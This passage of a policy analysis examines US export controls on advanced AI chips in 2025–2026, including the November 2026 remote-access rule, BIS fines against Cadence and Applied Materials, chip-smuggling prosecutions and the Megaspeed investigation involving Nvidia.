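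An independent laboratory in the United States had to test every shipment before export. This was a security check, but it also brought chips made in Taiwan into the country, where a new 25 per cent tariff applied to them. The government could therefore collect its share as an import duty instead of an export tax.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than in Johor. This is an odd result for a policy meant to keep computing power from China, although the administration could defend it by arguing that the new policy's conditions applied to sales it had examined inside China, while purchases through foreign subsidiaries were a familiar route for diversion.

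Kessler's stated reason in BIS's announcement was that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." Some members of both parties in Congress wanted tighter limits. A few days before Trump's decision, the Republican senator Pete Ricketts and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had introduced a bill to bar licences for chips better than those China could already buy. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved, with votes from both parties, a bill that would let Congress block such sales as it can block arms sales.

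### The missing replacement

The Commerce Department came closest to a general replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule with a draft that it sent to other agencies in early 2026 and withdrew in March. Meanwhile, the unamended text caused a problem that BIS had probably not foreseen.

For the more powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for buyers with a Chinese parent company into the section of the EAR that contained its new worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could not tell whether the 2023 requirement still applied. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), a post on a trade-law blog, traces the confusion to the May 2025 announcement.

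BIS settled the question more than a year later, on 31 May 2026, by stating in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the policy of non-enforcement had never covered buyers with a parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. It also said that genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise complying did not have to stop using chips they already had. This concession matters because a Chinese-owned data centre in South-East Asia may have bought its servers while the policy was unclear.

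In July BIS eased its rules so that the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies could receive AI chips in the country without a licence. BIS cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its commitment to prevent diversion, and a May 2025 agreement on AI under which the UAE would match its own AI projects with investment in American data centres. Lutnick had proposed including export controls in trade deals, and this deal did so, but the main American contribution was to relax the controls.

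### The November 2026 rule

The affiliates rule had been in force for six weeks and suspended for a year when its suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. Trade officials had met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end date to 10 January 2027. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China had also extended the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American entities by two months.

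A week later, on 16 November, the administration moved in the opposite direction. BIS released an interim final rule on renting AI chips as Trump left for a meeting with Xi in Shenzhen. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day they were due to meet.

Renting chips had been the largest gap in the controls. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley, 2026), so a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could usually rent one abroad. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) names Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent among the companies that data centres in the region could lawfully serve. It describes the new rule as aimed at operators such as Megaspeed, a Singapore company that both Singapore and the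 United States are investigating.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of that gap by regulating the chips instead of the rental. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions." The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

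The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP, equivalent to about 758 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. A cluster of that size would draw roughly one megawatt, a tenth of the size that BIS had singled out for scrutiny in 2025. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s for V3. Each has the same peak performance as an H100, so together they come to 32.4 million TPP, 2.7 times the limit. But the rule limits the size of a cluster, not how long the customer uses it. The 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 would take about five months on 758 chips, if the smaller cluster worked equally well. The limit would slow a developer like DeepSeek more than stop it, though it would be a serious obstacle to training much larger models.

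An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading work over several connected buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and balance workloads as one system. The firm also calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, which matters to operators who relied on the old advice.

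BIS will review applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. The government can therefore approve large rentals, and could offer to do so in later talks with China.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files reports, monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Exempt companies still need a licence to supply significant computing power to Chinese customers. The exemption gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google an advantage over local operators, and Garekar expects it to create two classes of data centre in Singapore. The exemption has a security rationale, since American agents can inspect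 an American company's records more easily, but it also serves the administration's commercial aims.

The new requirement applies to Malaysia despite the promises it made in 2025. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may restrict their exports to the United States or downgrade their status under the EAR. Singapore's ministries replied that they did not condone companies using Singapore to evade other countries' export controls, and that they were talking with American officials about "trusted access" for Singaporean firms.

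The last part of the rule gives foundries and packagers fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is uncontrolled if its designer comes from a country that needs a licence for AI chips. It also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after BIS announced that it would do so. BIS kept the licence exception for chips used in manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

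| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where a buyer without a Chinese parent needs a licence | Everywhere, with broad exceptions for 18 partner countries | The countries that needed one before 2025, plus five more |
| National limits | 790 million TPP for most countries over three years | None |
| Renting to Chinese companies | Restricted mainly through conditions on authorised buyers | Licence above 12 million TPP, at any data centre |
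| American companies abroad | Authorisation, with limits on computing power placed abroad | Exempt in the five new countries if suppliers report |
| Model weights | Licence for the most capable closed models | No control |

The new rule covers far fewer countries and deals more directly with Chinese customers. Poland can again buy chips without a licence, but Malaysia needs one. Under the older rule, the government would have known where most large shipments went, while the new one depends on BIS having picked the right countries. If traders move to a sixth country, the commerce secretary can add it to the list, but only after someone notices the move.

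The most unusual thing about the rule was who wrote it. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written it, but did not explain why. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The rule lists BIS officials as the contacts for questions, so the agency will still have to administer it. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a Commerce Department trying hard to show that it was cracking down, after press reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. BIS's statement fits two possible explanations. The White House may have taken the work away from a department it no longer trusted, or Commerce may have wanted to distance itself from a rule that would anger China just before a summit.

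Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. On 5 December, BIS's news page listed nothing newer than the rule, but the page is incomplete, since it omits the November extension for affiliates. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, nine days after the suspension of the affiliates rule is due to end.

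## Fines, prosecutions and enforcement capacity in 2025 and 2026

Fines rose sharply after the conference. For calendar 2025, BIS reported $108 million in civil penalties, up from $10 million in 2024, and $216 million in criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution, up from $6 million. BIS calls the combined rise an 18-fold increase, although its rounded figures give about 20-fold.

The rise in civil penalties in 2025 is measured against a single low year of the Biden administration. In 2023, BIS fined Seagate $300 million for breaking the controls on sales to Huawei, nearly three times its civil total for 2025. In a joint statement with Commerce in November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) nonetheless called the rise "an eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration".

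Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design tools, accounts for most of the civil total. BIS fined the company $95.3 million in July 2025. BIS suspended half of the fine until Cadence paid its criminal penalty, but counted the full amount in the total.

BIS also gives $108 million as its total for civil penalties in fiscal 2025, which began in October 2024. That figure equals the sum of ten settlements in its annual report. The Biden administration reached five of them, together worth $5.9 million. BIS may have used the same figure for two different periods.

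### How the law limits a fine

The maximum civil fine for each violation in 2025 was $374,474 or twice the transaction's value, whichever was greater, so the fixed sum set the maximum only for transactions worth less than $187,237.

BIS's largest fine since the conference shows the effect of the second limit. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, paid $252 million to settle allegations over 56 shipments worth about $126 million, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026).

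- At the fixed sum: 56 × $374,474 = about $21 million
- At twice the value: 2 × $126 million = $252 million

BIS imposed the second amount, the legal maximum. The fixed sum set the maximum for Luminultra Technologies, which sold $33,661 of testing equipment for delivery to Iran. Twice the value of the sale was about $67,000, but the fixed sum allowed a fine of up to $748,948 for two violations. BIS fined the company $685,051.

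In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove that the defendant broke the rules wilfully, and individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years. BIS can impose a fine without proving wilfulness, though its more serious civil charges require knowledge. Cadence admitted that it had "reason to know, including awareness of a high probability" that front companies were passing its products to a Chinese military university, according to Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action*. The firm notes that members of Congress had criticised BIS in late 2024 for not using this full definition of knowledge. BIS could apply the same reasoning to a chip seller who ignored obvious red flags.

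A company can face criminal and administrative cases at the same time. Cadence pleaded guilty to criminal charges and also settled with BIS. The Justice Department fined it $118 million, and Cadence paid the two agencies just over $140 million in total after each suspended part of its penalty, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Cadence Pleads Guilty, Fined for Illegal Chip Design Tech Exports to China* (2025).

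### The main civil penalties since March 2025

| Date | Company | Fine | Value of goods | Conduct | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Alpha and Omega Semiconductor | $4.25 million | Not stated | About 1,650 power controllers and related parts for Huawei | China |
| July 2025 | Cadence | $95.3 million, half suspended | $45.3 million | Chip-design tools for a military university | China |
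| July 2025 | Andritz | $1.6 million | $3.2 million | Refiner plates sent from Germany | Russia |
| September 2025 | Luminultra | $685,051 | $33,661 | Testing equipment and false statements | Iran |
| September 2025 | Hallewell Ventures | $374,474 | Not stated | A business jet flown from the Maldives | Russia |
| February 2026 | Applied Materials | $252.5 million | $126 million | Chipmaking tools sent through South Korea to SMIC | China |

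None of these fines was for AI chips. The two largest, against Cadence and Applied Materials, concerned tools for designing and making chips. Applied Materials sent its equipment to SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, between November 2020 and July 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million BIS penalty*. Both companies had received government subpoenas before 2025, so Lutnick and Kessler inherited the investigations. The best evidence of a change in policy is therefore the size of the fines.

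Measured by fines as a share of the value of the goods, BIS does seem to have become harsher. In November 2024 it fined the chipmaker GlobalFoundries $500,000 for sending $17.1 million of silicon wafers to a Chinese company on the Entity List, about 3 per cent of their value, while Applied Materials paid 200 per cent. The two cases may have differed in seriousness, and BIS gives large discounts to companies that report themselves, so harsher policy probably explains only part of the gap. Andritz paid exactly half the value of its goods, which suggests that BIS still treats some violations leniently.

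### Prosecutions for chip smuggling

AI chips feature in the criminal cases instead. By November 2026 the Department of Justice had charged 17 defendants in six investigations since Trump returned to office, over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. The department did not name the defendants in its statement.

The largest publicly identified case involves servers made by Super Micro, a California company. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder who was also an executive and board member, and two other men with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through intermediary companies in South-East Asia. If the servers cost $40,000 per chip, they would contain about 62,500 chips, more than the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed unvetted buyers in most countries to import over three years. Prosecutors have yet to prove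 the charges.

Smaller cases involved similar routes. In October 2025, a businessman and his company in Texas pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s. The next month, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over the export of 400 Nvidia A100s to China through South-East Asia, allegedly using a Tampa company that posed as a property business.

Prosecutors announced the Texas plea on 8 December 2025, the day Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. Exporting H200s without a licence remained a crime, but Trump's decision made it harder to argue that the chips were too dangerous for China to have.

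These cases fit Lutnick's account of people diverting chips for money, and some of the conduct was recent. They also show that BIS and prosecutors can trace servers through several owners, at least when someone in the United States arranges the sale. When the reseller and buyer are both abroad, prosecutors may be able to bring charges without getting the defendants into court.

### Arrests, convictions and the Entity List

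The Department of Commerce's *First Year Accomplishments under Secretary Howard W. Lutnick* credits BIS with 113 arrests, 62 convictions and 2,526 months of prison time, but gives no figures for the year before. BIS's annual report gives slightly higher numbers for fiscal 2025, with 65 convictions and 2,668 months. The only criminal enforcement figure that BIS compares with 2024 is indictments, which rose from 112 to 162, or 45 per cent, far less than the fines did.

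Many of the convictions had nothing to do with chips or China. Some involved guns bound for Mexico, aircraft parts, or goods bound for Russia. Convictions tend to come long after an investigation begins, so those from the administration's first year mostly resulted from investigations that began before it took office.

BIS probably listed fewer parties in 2025 than in 2024. It added 142 parties to the Entity List in 2025, compared with 140 Chinese parties in a single package in December 2024. The 2025 count may also include companies that the Biden administration listed in January. Over 80 of the additions came within days of the March conference. Commerce's larger total of 158 includes additions to the Unverified List, which covers parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm.

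BIS has been stricter about licences for companies already on the list. It granted 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025, which it compares with more than 2,100 under Biden, most of them for sales to SMIC and Huawei. The fall is steep even allowing for the difference between nine months and four years.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, has been the most politically damaging, but it has so far produced no fines or charges. According to the Department of Justice, Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 over possible export violations. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department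 then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The case became a scandal in November 2026, after reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had had a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), whom American officials suspect of spying for China. China denies that she is a spy, and Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls, according to *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne.

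Another allegation concerns Commerce's own handling of the Megaspeed investigation. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) and Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) both relay a New York Times account of contact between Nvidia's lawyer and the investigators. Much of that account comes from unnamed officials. According to the account, Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS staff in August 2025 and said that Kessler had given the company permission to contact them about the case. The staff declined a meeting and forwarded the emails. Within hours, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce later paused its work.

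The order of events does not prove that Nvidia caused the pause. According to the same account, Commerce acted at the Justice Department's request, and a regulator may reasonably stop work when prosecutors take over. But if Kessler did give permission, he gave a company direct access to the investigators examining its sales, in a year when other exporters complained that they could not get answers from BIS.

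On 19 November 2026, Representatives Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked Lutnick whether his department had allowed Nvidia to interfere with enforcement. They requested answers and documents by 1 December. BIS replied publicly that it enforces the rules strictly and aggressively, including against chip smuggling. Nvidia said it consults officials to answer their questions and ask for guidance. Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened a separate investigation into the administration's dealings with the company, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*.

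Jensen Huang resigned that month, but Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*, the board said that information from the government had left it confident he posed no national security risk.

On 1 December Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, answered questions under oath from two House committees for more than 11 hours. In his prepared statement he said that Nvidia had complied with the law and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, and that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the Republican majority, lists what he could not recall or did not know, including how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made and why it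 had stopped selling to the company.

Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. His admission to the committee was about smuggling in general and does not establish that Megaspeed took part.

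Members of both parties now want to know whether the government ever warned Nvidia. The company says it blocked Megaspeed voluntarily, although BIS had neither put the firm on the Entity List nor sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence, according to Gioino's *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (2026). BIS may have held back at first to avoid alerting a suspect, but that reason became much weaker after agents inspected Megaspeed's premises in June 2025. Nvidia's block covered only its own sales, whereas an Entity List entry would have bound every supplier of goods under US controls. Megaspeed was still not on the list on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026).

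Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has publicly blamed Lutnick for the delay. Singapore's government says it asked for American help in September 2025 and received little, yet the administration has since restricted chip exports to Singapore over the risk of diversion. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, has ordered Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro. He also asked for a list of every licence-requirement letter BIS has sent since January 2025. His committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

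As of 1 December, there were no public charges or court filings against Megaspeed.

### Money and staff

David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that the risks to American technology had "never been higher". He cited the fines against Cadence, Applied Materials and the engineering company Exyte, and a proposed budget increase of 123 per cent for 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* (2026). BIS refers to a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff in 2026, but its annual report doesn't give the number of agents, which was about 150 in 2024. The Commerce Department as a whole cut its workforce from 52,000 to 40,000 in Lutnick's first year, but its summary doesn't give separate figures for BIS.

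BIS has few people to watch goods once they leave the United States. In fiscal 2025 it completed 1,840 checks on foreign buyers in 73 countries, and officers stationed at embassies and consulates did about 88 per cent of them. Estevez had estimated that there were more than 30 million export transactions a year, so BIS checked roughly one in 16,000. Agents choose targets by risk, so they check a larger share of the risky transactions. But 1,786 of the checks took place after shipment, when a dishonest buyer may already have moved the goods.

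BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in 2025, down from the more than 40,000 a year that Estevez had described. The average processing time rose only from 60 days to 62, despite a 43-day government shutdown. That average covers only the applications BIS processed, so it may understate how long exporters with difficult cases have been waiting.

Congress may give BIS stronger penalties before the agency has many more investigators. Pending bills could raise fines further, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (September 2026). A higher limit would allow larger fines in cases like that of Applied Materials, where BIS imposed the maximum. On 4 December the Republican chairmen of the two House committees that had questioned Huang called for export control legislation before the end of the year.

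### Heavier fines and less outreach

CSIS also found that government training and outreach had slowed as penalties rose. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, likewise says the Commerce Department stresses enforcement and engages less with industry, and proposes four steps to keep the compliance burden manageable. These findings match Kessler's instructions to his staff in March 2025.

BIS can cite in its defence that its exporter services office answered 35,516 telephone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, about 15 per cent more than the year before. But exporters can ask only about problems they know of, and confusing rules could also have led to more inquiries.

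It is unclear whether BIS held an Update Conference in 2026. In its annual report, the passage on help for exporters does not mention one, but it also omits the March 2025 conference.

Kessler argued for heavier penalties because too many companies had treated export controls as "a cost of doing business", in a remark quoted by Torres Trade Law. The argument has some merit. If a company expects to lose only 3 per cent of a sale's value when BIS catches it, paying the fine can be cheaper than giving up the customer. With a fine of 200 per cent, a company making a 20 per cent profit on such sales would lose money on average if BIS caught more than about one in ten. Keeping a distance from industry also makes it harder for companies to lobby their regulators, and the Megaspeed allegations illustrate the risk of such lobbying.

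Axelrod argued that BIS "can't succeed by end-use checks and investigations alone" and needed companies to invest in compliance, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says*. He was in charge of enforcement when BIS fined Seagate, and he thought large fines worked best alongside advice. A fine deters only a company that understands the rule and can recognise a suspicious order. Nvidia and Applied Materials can pay specialist lawyers to explain both. Small distributors and freight forwarders, which often handle servers on their way to smugglers, are more likely to depend on free training from BIS.
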